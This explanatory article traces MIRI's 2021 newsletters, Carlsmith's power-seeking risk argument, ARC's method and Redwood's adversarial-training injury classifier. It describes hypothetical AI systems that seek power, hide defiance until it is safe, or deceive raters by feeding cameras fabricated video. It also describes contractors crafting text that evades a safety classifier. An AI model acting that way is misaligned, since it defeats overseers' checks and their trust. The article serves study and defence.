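# What MIRI's 2021 newsletters reported about the wider AI alignment field: Anthropic, ARC, Redwood Research and Eliciting Latent Knowledge

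## The 2021 newsletters and the papers, grants and jobs they listed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including systems more capable than people. In 2021 MIRI published a newsletter almost every month. Each issue ended with a list headed "News and links", mostly about work done elsewhere. That year the lists covered a group of departures from OpenAI and three new organisations: Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Redwood Research. They also included papers, grants, jobs and training.

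Much of this material relies on the idea of existential risk, the risk of an event, such as extinction, that would destroy humanity's long-term potential. MIRI and many of the people it linked to thought that badly aligned AI could be such an event, especially if someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the broad range of intellectual work that people do. AI systems in 2021 were more limited. Language models, neural networks trained to predict text, had drawn wide attention in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, but ChatGPT was not released until November 2022.

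### How an issue was built

Rob Bensinger wrote the newsletter. As MIRI's outreach coordinator, Bensinger (2015) had promised readers updates on MIRI's activities and on "relevant news items". The 2021 issues kept to that order, with MIRI's own research, talks and finances first and outside links after them. Some issues opened with a lead announcement, which in several cases was about "finite factored sets", a mathematical framework by the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant for reasoning about time and cause.

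Most links got a sentence or less. The May issue mentioned Carlsmith's (2021) long report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, in the same sentence as another writer's request for examples of AI systems turning on their operators. Bensinger occasionally commented on a link. In the February issue, he linked to a talk in which Connor Leahy called GPT-3 "our last warning shot", but he noted that MIRI staff did not necessarily endorse the claim.

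Issues often came out after the month in their title. MIRI (2021) posted the March issue on 1 April, and the next issue was for May.

| Issue | Published | Main outside items |
|---|---|---|
| January | early 2021 | Database of AI safety research; DeepMind on agents that can tamper with their feedback; Facebook's forecasting platform; COVID-19 risk calculator |
| February | 2 March | Departures from OpenAI; OpenAI's image models DALL-E and CLIP; Leahy's talk on GPT-3 |
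| March | 1 April | *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*; interview with Brian Christian, author of *The Alignment Problem*; Vitalik Buterin on prediction markets |
| May | 18 May | Carlsmith's report; three DeepMind safety papers; summary of 70 papers on interpreting models; launch of ARC |
| June | 1 July | Launch of Anthropic; open call from two grant funds |
| July | 3 August | Among the MIRI updates: Daniel Filan of UC Berkeley on finite factored sets |
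| August | 31 August | Redwood Research job notice; Holden Karnofsky's career guide; Carlsmith on the computing power of the brain |
| September | 29 September | Karnofsky's "most important century" essays; PhD fellowship in AI safety; OpenAI's code-writing model Codex |
| October | 7 October | Redwood's research project (the lead item); Alex Turner on convergent incentives; UK National AI Strategy |
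| November | 6 November | OpenAI's maths solver; Open Philanthropy's call for proposals; jobs at Lightcone; machine learning bootcamp |
| December | 31 December | Guide to independent alignment research; summer fellowship |

The list is mainly useful as evidence of by when MIRI, a well-informed organisation, had noticed something. Carlsmith dated his report April 2021, for example, and Bensinger linked to it on 18 May. The list is a poor guide to importance. The launch of ARC came last in the May issue, and in January a calculator for COVID-19 infection risk had its own entry beside DeepMind's safety research. Bensinger gave no rule for choosing items, so an omission proves little. Not everything by outsiders went under "News and links" either. The September issue listed an essay by Carlsmith on decision theory, a subject close to MIRI's own work, among the MIRI updates.

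MIRI was also an interested party, and its views were far from typical of its field. In a survey included in the June issue, Bensinger asked 44 people working on long-term AI risk how likely AI systems were to cause an existential catastrophe by not doing what their deployers intended. The mean answer was about 40% and the median 30%, and people at MIRI were more pessimistic than those at most organisations. The gap did not close later. *The Problem*, a later statement of MIRI's position, called human extinction "the default outcome" if governments do not halt development. An editor with such views had more reason to notice work on catastrophic risk than work on, say, bias in hiring software.

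### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

Joe Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety work in 2021. He wrote the report for one of its research projects, but said in the announcement, *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, that the views in it were his own and unstable. The report is worth following in full because it breaks the worry behind many of the newsletter's other links into steps and gives a probability for each.

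Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on models of the world, and those models are accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining power over people.

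Money, computing resources and freedom from interference help with many objectives, so a capable planner may have a reason to acquire them even if it doesn't value power for its own sake. Writers on AI risk call this idea instrumental convergence. Carlsmith contrasts the resulting danger with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stop the people cleaning it up, as a power-seeking system would.

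The table below lists the six premises. Their labels come from Thorstad (2026), *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, and their credences, or subjective probabilities, come from *AI Probability Trees*, which summarizes Carlsmith's figures. Each credence assumes that all the premises above it are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Running product |
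|---|---|---|
| Possibility: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, yet look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Power-Seeking: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with an impact on the scale of more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
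| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 40% on Disempowerment leaves considerable room for recovery. Carlsmith expected early failures to lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements and perhaps outright bans. Accidents at nuclear plants have similarly led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and ethical objections have held back human cloning. But correction could fail. Capabilities might rise too quickly for anyone to learn from the early failures. Safer methods might be so expensive, or perform so poorly, that cautious developers lose ground to reckless ones. Or a misaligned system might behave well for years after deployment because open defiance was not yet worth the risk of getting caught.

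Carlsmith rounded the product to about 5% and, in May 2022, raised the estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes in the individual credences can produce a shift of that size. Adding ten percentage points to every credence except the one on Catastrophe brings the product to 12%, while subtracting ten points from each brings it below 2%.

One of the report's invited reviewers raised an objection based on that sensitivity in the discussion under *Reviews of "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"*. The reviewer, whom Carlsmith addresses as Ben, had given credences that multiplied out to 0.4% and was surprised, having expected something closer to a couple of percent. Ben suspected that the number of steps had lowered the figure. People hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain, so each further premise lowers the total whether or not it adds real doubt. Another commenter noted that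 ten irrelevant conditions, each held at 99%, would cut an estimate by about a tenth.

Carlsmith replied that the bias was a real possibility and that he was thinking about how to address it. As a precaution, the report already included an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, and other versions stated in terms of the probability that things go well. Carlsmith also called the product of the premises' probabilities a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the six premises is false. If a catastrophe really does require many things to go wrong, a short argument would hide that, which is a reason to keep the long one. The objection weakens the 5% as a forecast but does not show that any premise is mistaken.

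Other readers put in their own probabilities and got very different totals. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% at first and perhaps 4% on reflection. The philosopher David Thorstad, another reviewer, arrived at 0.00002%, which one commenter found laughable. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, agreed with the report's conclusion and praised its clarity in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which Bensinger listed in December as MIRI's own news. Carlsmith said he hoped to make disagreement productive rather than defend a particular number, and the six steps did help readers find where they disagreed, though they didn't bring them to agreement.

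### Other papers on the list

Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking both depend heavily on instrumental convergence, and by 2021 some researchers, prominently Alex Turner, were trying to express that idea mathematically. Thorstad describes a model that Turner and colleagues published that year, in which power is an agent's ability to reach valuable states in the future. They aimed to show that, in a defined sense, most reward functions (rules that score outcomes for the agent) favour keeping options open. This matters for safety because an agent that has been switched off has no options left.

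Turner's post in MIRI's October issue extended this line of work to agents with "VNM-coherent" preferences. Such preferences satisfy the consistency conditions of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, so an agent that has them can be described as maximising expected utility. Abram Demski of MIRI commented that the post "could be pretty important", because earlier arguments about what makes an agent goal-directed had been quite informal.

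Thorstad thinks that theorems of this kind, even when correct, prove too little. Showing that power would help an agent reach its goals does not show that the agent will pursue power, and it is a much stronger claim that the agent will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad compares power to money, which would serve many of Thorstad's own aims but does not make robbing a bank attractive, even with no prospect of getting caught, because other values stand in the way. Anyone arguing that AI systems will seek power catastrophically must therefore show that these systems will lack such values or hold them too weakly.

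Thorstad doubts that they will. Language models grasp moral considerations well, and when Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it said no and explained why. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot's answers in conversation reveal little about what an agent does when it has something to gain, and Carlsmith's argument already allows for systems that behave well as long as misbehaviour brings them no benefit. The distinction between what is useful and what an agent will pursue is harder to dismiss. Carlsmith puts the probability of Alignment Difficulty at 40%, so he accepts that developers may find it manageable to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways.

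The May issue also listed only the titles of papers from DeepMind's safety researchers. *Alignment of Language Agents* considers what can go wrong when developers accidentally give a language system the wrong objective, including deceptive and manipulative output. *An EPIC Way to Evaluate Reward Functions* presents a way to measure how much two reward functions differ without training an agent on each.

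Some entries were about how quickly capabilities were rising. In MIRI's August issue, Bensinger linked to a separate report in which Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain at its tasks. Carlsmith thought that, given the right software, 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second was likely enough, and that 10^15 was more likely than not to suffice. The estimate doesn't cover when anyone would find that software.

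MIRI's November issue reported that OpenAI had trained a system to solve maths word problems. On a test that a small sample of 9–12-year-olds also took, the children scored 60% and the system 55%, so OpenAI described it as solving about 90% as many problems as "real kids". The comparison was rough because the sample was so small, but the result was newsworthy in late 2021. By 2026, school problems of this kind no longer separate the leading models, and AI systems are solving open problems in research mathematics.

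The October issue also reported that the British government, in its National AI Strategy, said it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. This was notable because the field had worked mostly outside government, though the statement did not commit the government to spending or legislation.

### Grants, jobs and training

Much of the rest of the list was practical, and it shows that the field had money to give away but too few people to fund. Many of the openings came from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The movement had made AI risk a priority.

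In June Jonas Vollmer announced that two effective altruism funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, would accept applications at any time instead of in separate rounds. According to MIRI's June issue, they would consider grants from $1,000 to $500,000, and more in some cases. They would pay for scholarships, career exploration, local groups, entrepreneurial projects and time away from teaching, and could leave a grant out of their public reports if the recipient wished.

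Open Philanthropy's call in November was narrower, asking for alignment projects that work with deep learning systems, the large neural networks behind models such as GPT-3. The topics included interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, and Chris Olah wrote the guidance for applicants on that topic. Proposals were due on 10 January 2022. MIRI's September issue listed the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety, which the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, offered to people planning to start a PhD in 2022.

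Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also gave MIRI about $4.3 million in cryptocurrency directly. Bensinger reported this at the top of the May issue, separately from the outside links, along with a gift of about $15.6 million from an anonymous supporter. These were MIRI's two largest individual donations up to then. The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of their gift a year until 2025.

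MIRI recommended Redwood more warmly than any other employer in the year's job notices. The November issue listed jobs at Lightcone Infrastructure, the new name of the team behind LessWrong, a discussion site where much alignment research first appeared. Lightcone was hiring software engineers to work on the site and on grant-making, and a generalist to help build a campus for people interested in rationality and the long-term future.

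Redwood and Lightcone were also hosting a free training course, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), from 3 to 22 January 2022. Students, professionals and researchers could apply. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood had designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy. MIRI's December issue advertised a three-month summer fellowship for 2022, Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS). Its fellows would look for lessons about alignment in other complex systems, such as evolution, brains, language and social structures.

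Readers who relied on the newsletter had little time to apply. The November issue came out on 6 November, nine days before the bootcamp deadline, and the December issue came out sixteen days before the fellowship deadline. In the December issue, Bensinger also linked to a guide by the researcher John Wentworth on starting independent alignment research.

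## The departures from OpenAI and the founding of ARC and Anthropic

In MIRI's February issue, Bensinger reported in one line that safety researchers including Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Chris Olah had left OpenAI. He did not say why they left or where they were going. OpenAI (2020) had announced Amodei's departure two months earlier, on 29 December, and Christiano left at the end of January.

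Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research. He had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and set the company's research direction with Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI said he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably involve less product development and more research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wished them well and said he looked forward to working with them.

In the LessWrong discussion under *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, commenters listed others who had left, including Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy work, and the researchers Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann. They added Daniela Amodei, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell based on LinkedIn profiles. One commenter thought the departures made OpenAI look worse for AI risk. Another pointed out that the company had just hired Jan Leike to lead its alignment team. A commenter later estimated that 90%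 of the people discussed in the thread had ended up at Anthropic.

### Why they left

In 2021, outsiders knew very little about why the researchers had left OpenAI. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that year that they had left "en masse for poorly-understood reasons", in a passage preserved on the wiki page *Paul Christiano*.

Christiano was the first of the three to explain his departure at length, in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session that began on 30 April 2021. He said he had left mainly to do more conceptual and theoretical work, and would have moved sooner if a colleague's departure had not left him managing the alignment team. He was reluctant to speak for the others, but said the timing was not entirely a coincidence, because many of the people he talked to at OpenAI had left and he had less reason to stay. He still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do applied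 alignment work, which suggests he did not leave in protest.

Amodei later explained his departure in increasingly blunt terms. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reported that he left because he wanted to build a more trusted model. In a later interview summarised by The Decoder, he said he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, who made the key decisions about governance and releases. He denied that technical disagreements were the cause. In June 2026, according to Business Today (2026), he told Bloomberg there was no point arguing when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them".

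Kevin Roose published the most detailed account in *The Atlantic* in September 2026, after interviewing more than 150 people. According to 龙's Chinese-language summary, *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, the quarrel began with a 2017 fundraising idea. Five people told Roose that Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed auctioning rights to the company's future AGI to governments, including those of the major powers. In an email that December, Amodei objected that this would worsen an arms race. OpenAI told *The Atlantic* that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

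Over the next few years, Amodei kept a record of times he believed Altman had misled him. During the private test of GPT-3, for example, he asked for the list of approved customers, and later said he had found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned.

The exit was less friendly than OpenAI's notice suggested. 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), another summary of Roose's article, describes a private chat group in which seven people planned whom to recruit, where to find money and how many processors they would need. They called their negotiations with OpenAI, which covered how many staff could leave, whether they could take research materials and whether each side could criticise the other in public, "The Divorce". When the seven announced their departure at a staff meeting, OpenAI removed them from the call and locked their laptops.

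Most of this comes from people with a stake in the story, including Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's main rival. The 2017 email is stronger evidence because it predates the rivalry by three years, but it doesn't show that safety was the only cause. According to The Decoder, Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter and biographer of Altman, found plenty of support for the safety explanation but also a history of personal slights and power struggles, especially between Brockman and Amodei. Both probably mattered, but nothing published so far shows how much each contributed or that everyone who left had the same motives.

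### ARC and Christiano's research method

*Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) introduced Christiano's new organisation, ARC, on 27 April as a nonprofit for "intent alignment", which means getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want. In MIRI's May newsletter, Bensinger gave ARC's name and two links for further reading. He did not mention that ARC consisted of one person, or that Christiano saw a good chance of "big alignment improvements within the next few years".

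ARC had received a little over $260,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to the EA Forum wiki page *Alignment Research Center*. It also took money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Christiano later said that ARC had returned the money to the bankruptcy estate.

Bensinger linked to an essay in which Christiano explained his research method. Christiano wanted to rule out what he called egregious misalignment, where an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. He started by proposing a way to train an AI, then looked for a plausible story in which that training produced an egregiously misaligned system. He filled in the details of each story to see whether it contradicted itself or known facts. A single story that held up was enough to reject the proposal, even if the events in it were unlikely. He then revised the proposal and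 tried again.

The essay works through three rounds of this:

1. **Human feedback.** A model predicts what a set of cameras will show after each possible action, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans that rate well. In the failure story, the model understands the world better than the raters do. The AI finds a plan that quietly gathers resources and uses them to feed the cameras a fiction, which looks better than any real outcome.
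2. **Assistants for the raters.** Other AI systems point out consequences that the raters missed. But the model may know about events that no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer, and that knowledge may be too complex to split into pieces that an assistant could check.
3. **Only models that people can understand.** The search is limited to models of the world that make sense to a person. Christiano's first objection was that an AI might predict everything by simulating atoms, without using any human concepts. He then found a flaw in his own story, because a computer cannot run a detailed physical simulation that includes itself. A weaker version survived, in which the AI's concepts are merely alien to people, and he went back to looking for a better proposal.

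Rejecting a proposal because of a single counterexample resembles the way computer scientists judge an algorithm by its worst case. The method is fast and doesn't require knowing what neural networks will learn. Karnofsky wrote in *AI alignment research links* that alignment theorists, with no experiments to correct them, can spend years on "fake progress". The counterexample rule addresses this weakness by giving them something to check every day.

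The Alignment Research Center says on its website that the method may miss strategies that would work because of some structure in realistic models. The safety of a proposal that survives also depends on how well its critics can imagine failures. Christiano did not expect a proof of safety, and he thought a workable proposal would still need years of engineering. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, and thought most people around him were more doubtful.

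ARC used this method in its December 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. ARC later built a second team, ARC Evals, to test what AI models could do, and that team became the independent nonprofit METR. In 2024, Christiano joined the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His MATS profile lists him as a technical adviser there and as ARC's executive director.

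ARC itself still works on theory. Its post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to use facts about a model's internal structure to estimate how likely it is to fail catastrophically, without waiting for tests to reveal a failure. Developers could then train the model to lower that estimate. The post calls this a "hoped-for pipeline", so the quick improvements Christiano thought likely in 2021 have taken longer than he expected.

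### Anthropic's launch

In MIRI's June newsletter, Bensinger reported that Dario and Daniela Amodei had launched Anthropic to develop "large-scale AI systems that are steerable, interpretable, and robust". The quoted wording came from Anthropic's 28 May launch notice (Anthropic, 2021).

According to the same notice, Anthropic had raised $124 million, a detail Bensinger left out. That was about eight times the largest gift MIRI had received. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. The other investors included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Dario Amodei was its chief executive and his sister Daniela was its president. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according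 to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*.

Bensinger also left out Amodei's statement that Anthropic wanted to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them. Amodei expected to focus on research "in the immediate term", but he said from the start that products would follow.

Anthropic planned to make large models more reliable, develop tools for understanding them, and integrate human feedback more closely into their development. Its researchers would test a training method by training a model and measuring the results, whereas Christiano could reject a method by reasoning alone.

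One of Anthropic's first papers, which Karnofsky summarised, shows how its approach differed from Christiano's. Earlier work had found that larger language models could be less truthful than smaller ones, apparently because they were better at reproducing common misconceptions. Anthropic's researchers found the same effect in their own models, but it disappeared when they preceded each question with 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. This is a useful result about the models they tested, but it would not be enough for Christiano's method, since a model can imitate an honest speaker without being honest when it matters.

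Christiano saw the two approaches as compatible. In his question-and-answer session, he said that strong teams working to align state-of-the-art models were an "unusually unambiguous good thing". Developers might fail simply by doing a poor job under pressure, he said, and practised teams would help prevent that. If alignment turned out to need new ideas, the same teams would test and adopt them.

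According to the EA Forum, Anthropic raised another $580 million in 2022 in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX. It had about 40 employees at the time. According to 龙, by September 2026 it had thousands of employees and was level with OpenAI in the race to AGI.

### Shared boards and funders

The new groups were closely connected from the beginning. Redwood Research's three board members in October 2021 were its chief executive Nate Thomas, Christiano and Karnofsky. Karnofsky also sat on the board of ARC, which was still a two-person organisation when he wrote about its first report. He is married to Daniela Amodei and was on OpenAI's board until 2021. He helped run Open Philanthropy, which funded ARC and got most of its money from Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's first investors.

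Karnofsky told his readers that he had read ARC's and Anthropic's papers partly because of personal connections, and he mentioned his marriage when he introduced Anthropic's work.

The field's small size explains much of the overlap. In the same October discussion, a member of Redwood's staff guessed that about 100 people worked on alignment because of existential risk: roughly 30 each in alignment organisations, industry labs and academia, and 10 on their own. In a group that small, anyone with relevant experience was likely to know the other candidates for a board seat. Because of these ties, outsiders could not treat one organisation's praise or funding of another as an independent judgement, though the ties are not evidence that anyone acted improperly.

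### The dispute over building frontier models

People who agreed that advanced AI was dangerous were divided over Anthropic. It had to build large models to study them, and critics thought that a company started by some of the people who had worked on GPT-3 would speed up the AI race its founders were worried about.

Soares made this case in late 2022, in a summary of his views that Bensinger wrote. He argued that alignment work did not need more capable systems, because researchers already had many that they did not understand, and that advancing the state of the art only shortened the time left. He considered Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind unusually careful compared with other developers, but thought they should stop advancing capabilities anyway.

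Anthropic replies that some problems appear, or become serious, only in the most capable models, and that a company needs such models to influence industry practice and government policy. Some people outside Anthropic partly agreed. The Redwood staff member who estimated the field's size preferred organisations devoted to alignment, but accepted that researchers might need the latest technology and might have to develop it in house.

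Anthropic's early research gives some support to each side. The fault described in the truthfulness finding grew with model size, so small models alone would have been a poor guide to it. But Transformer Circuits, the early project Karnofsky was most enthusiastic about, did not require a frontier system. Its researchers worked out some of the calculations inside a simplified language model.

A second disagreement is about how much difference one more lab makes. Christiano argued in 2021 that even if he worked full-time on speeding up AI, he would be a small part of a large effort, whereas he made up a much larger share of the work on safety. A commenter replied that people who are right about AI when most of the field is wrong could speed it up far out of proportion to their numbers. This objection applies more strongly to Anthropic than to Christiano, who was not trying to advance capabilities.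 Amodei had argued inside OpenAI in 2017 that larger models would be more intelligent, before most of the field accepted it, and his team's work helped to prove it.

By 2026 commercial pressure had become a larger part of the argument. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reported that Amodei admitted the company struggles to balance safety with profits. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". d’Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, argued that Anthropic's trillion-dollar stock market listing and the speed of its technology bring the disaster it warns about closer. The two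 sides disagree about how fast the race would have gone without Anthropic, and these criticisms show only that Anthropic is in it.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of AI in war tested the claim about influence in early 2026. The government barred Anthropic from Pentagon business and the company sued, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima. A lab without a leading model could hardly have had that dispute. But Altman responded by announcing that OpenAI had a deal to do classified work for the Pentagon.

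## Redwood Research and its injury classifier experiment

Redwood Research started in mid-2021, when Buck Shlegeris and a few others dropped another project to run experiments on AI safety. Shlegeris had worked at MIRI, according to Redwood Research. By October the nonprofit had ten staff. Nate Thomas was its chief executive, Shlegeris its chief technology officer and Bill Zito its chief operating officer.

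Redwood planned to do applied alignment research, taking ideas from theorists and working out how to apply them to real models. Its staff thought an AI company would adopt a safety method only if the pressure to use it outweighed the inconvenience. They hoped to reduce the inconvenience by solving the practical problems in advance.

This work cost much more than theory. Open Philanthropy made four early grants to Redwood totalling $9.42 million, more than 30 times what it had given ARC by July 2022. In August 2022 it added $10.7 million over 18 months, and a later $5.3 million brought its total to about $25.4 million. The EA Forum also records nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another backer of work on existential risk.

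### MIRI's endorsements

MIRI introduced Redwood to its readers in August 2021 with a job notice for an operations lead and a long endorsement from Soares. He praised the leaders' values, honesty and competence, and ranked Redwood "among the very best places to do machine-learning based alignment research". He thought it plausible that he would work there one day.

The October issue opened with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and senior researcher, explaining why he was excited about Redwood's project. The researchers were training a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to stop a language model from describing injuries when it continued a story. Yudkowsky said that he could usually predict a study's results from its description, and that this time he couldn't. He expected "success on the basic problem" but, as MIRI reported, he had four further questions:

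- Would people always be able to fool the classifier, even after Redwood retrained it on the examples that had fooled it before?
- Could they get violent continuations through clever prompts, without attacking the classifier directly?
- How much harmless text would the classifier have to reject in order to catch all the violence?
- If researchers trained a system to avoid something broader, such as high-impact actions, in a few domains, would it carry over to others on the first try?

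Redwood's job notices appeared below his comments. Redwood was hiring researchers, engineers and an office manager, and would pay people $30 an hour to try to trick the model.

The praise came before any results, since the project had begun only in early August. It also came from people close to Redwood. Shlegeris was a former colleague, and Soares had written a version of the document describing the project.

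### Why Redwood chose injuries

Redwood's concern was powerful AI, not violent fiction itself. In *Redwood Research's current project*, Shlegeris (2021) explained that a powerful AI system might one day be capable of something it must never do, such as killing everyone or deceiving its creators. People might be able to recognise such behaviour by studying an output carefully, but they could not do this for every output. Developers would need a classifier that approximated this careful judgement with much less effort and rejected anything doubtful.

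Injury in a story was a convenient substitute because people can usually recognise it but nobody can define it with a simple formula. Yudkowsky pointed out that a ban on characters speaking aloud would have served just as well. The people labelling the stories still needed rules for what counted as injury. Damage to skeletons and robots didn't count, and the labellers had to ask about vampires and the Terminator.

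In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues described the general problem as getting a system to perform well on average without a single catastrophic failure. They assumed that people can recognize a catastrophe when they examine one. Christiano, who had proposed the project, spent most of his time on cases where people can't recognize the catastrophe.

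### How the experiment worked

The researchers took excerpts of three sentences from fan fiction and had the system write a fourth sentence that did not introduce any physical injury. The experiment had five steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, further trained on fan fiction, proposed the next sentence.
2. **Classify.** A smaller model scored how likely the sentence was to involve an injury. It had learned from about 166,000 examples labelled by contractors, and the researchers counted any example marked "Unsure" as injurious.
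3. **Filter.** If the score was above a threshold, the system threw the sentence away and the generator tried again.
4. **Attack.** Contractors looked for injurious text that the classifier scored as safe.
5. **Retrain.** The researchers added the successful attacks to the training data, trained a new classifier and attacked again.

Adversarial training means searching for a model's failures and then training on them. Redwood did three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote examples by hand. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples to produce many more. In the third, contractors edited existing text with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

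The researchers then looked for the strictest threshold that would not noticeably harm the writing, and chose to reject any sentence that scored above roughly 0.2%. Raters compared the quality of filtered and unfiltered sentences for 5,000 prompts. If they preferred the filtered ones 50% of the time, filtering had not reduced quality. The table gives the results from Ziegler and colleagues for the original classifier and for the one trained on all three kinds of attack.

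| Measure | Original classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless text rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Quality after filtering | 49.3% | 49.4% |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The times without the tool come from a small test. They imply that retraining made attackers take 2.2 times as long, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 3.5. Ziegler and colleagues called the increase a tripling in the abstract published by the NeurIPS conference.

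### Answers to Yudkowsky's questions

People could still fool the retrained classifier, but it took them about twice as long. Examples that fooled the final classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too, which suggests that retraining had fixed old weaknesses without creating many new ones. The failures that contractors found also seemed milder. In the worst of ten sampled failures of the original classifier, a character tells another that the hand is "your only one". In the worst of ten from the final classifier, the text only hints that a character's father has died. But only one researcher rated these samples, and Ziegler and colleagues found more blatant failures when they used the tool themselves.

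The experiment did not settle whether prompts alone could get violence past the filter. Attackers could write the fourth sentence as well as the three before it, so their task was easier than the one Yudkowsky had in mind, which required getting the generator to produce that sentence. With ordinary prompts rather than attacks, each classifier missed two or three injuries out of 2,447, or about 0.1%.

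The classifier still missed some violence even when it rejected a quarter of harmless text. During story writing, it rejected 50–60% of the sentences the generator proposed. This did little damage to quality because a story can continue in many acceptable ways and the generator could try up to 100 times. Ziegler and colleagues warned that quality might suffer more in other tasks. For example, if a task has only one correct answer, the system can't replace it with another.

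Nobody tested whether the approach would work for a broader goal such as low impact. The closest evidence comes from different attacks on the same task. Training on handwritten and paraphrased examples made the classifier harder to beat with the editing tool, but Redwood later doubted how far even this improvement extended.

### Redwood's reassessment

In September 2022 Daniel Ziegler, the paper's lead author, posted a much less favourable account, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, under the username dmz (2022). Redwood had wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injurious sentence, but it "fell well short of that target". Failures still turned up in random samples, and adversarial training had neither made them rarer nor eliminated highly egregious failures. Ziegler said the tone of Redwood's original announcement had been too positive and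 that the team regretted giving a misleading impression.

Thomas had demonstrated the problem after the paper came out. In about 40 minutes with the editing tool, he produced a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass even the strict threshold.

Redwood had also made its attack tool look better than it was. It originally estimated that finding a failure cost about $8 with the tool and about $10,000 by labelling ordinary text at random. One reader pointed out that people deliberately looking for failures would do far better than random sampling even without a tool. The follow-up test confirmed this. Against the original classifier, the tool cut the average search from 20 minutes to 13, which was useful but far smaller than the roughly thousandfold saving in the original estimate. Ziegler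 still thought the tool would help more with blatant failures, which take many small edits to construct.

He offered several explanations for the weak results:

- **The contractors found the wrong failures.** Redwood had told them to get the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, so they wrote borderline cases. The classifier got little practice on blatant ones.
- **Retraining was too infrequent.** Redwood updated the model only once while collecting examples with its final tool, which let contractors reuse the same simple tactics. Ziegler suspected that the classifier had mostly learned to recognise the style of these attacks.
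- **The model was too small.** When the researchers replaced the strict threshold with an even 50% cut-off, the classifier labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-edited examples as safe, although most such examples were injurious. It had barely learned from the roughly 6,000 adversarial examples it was given.

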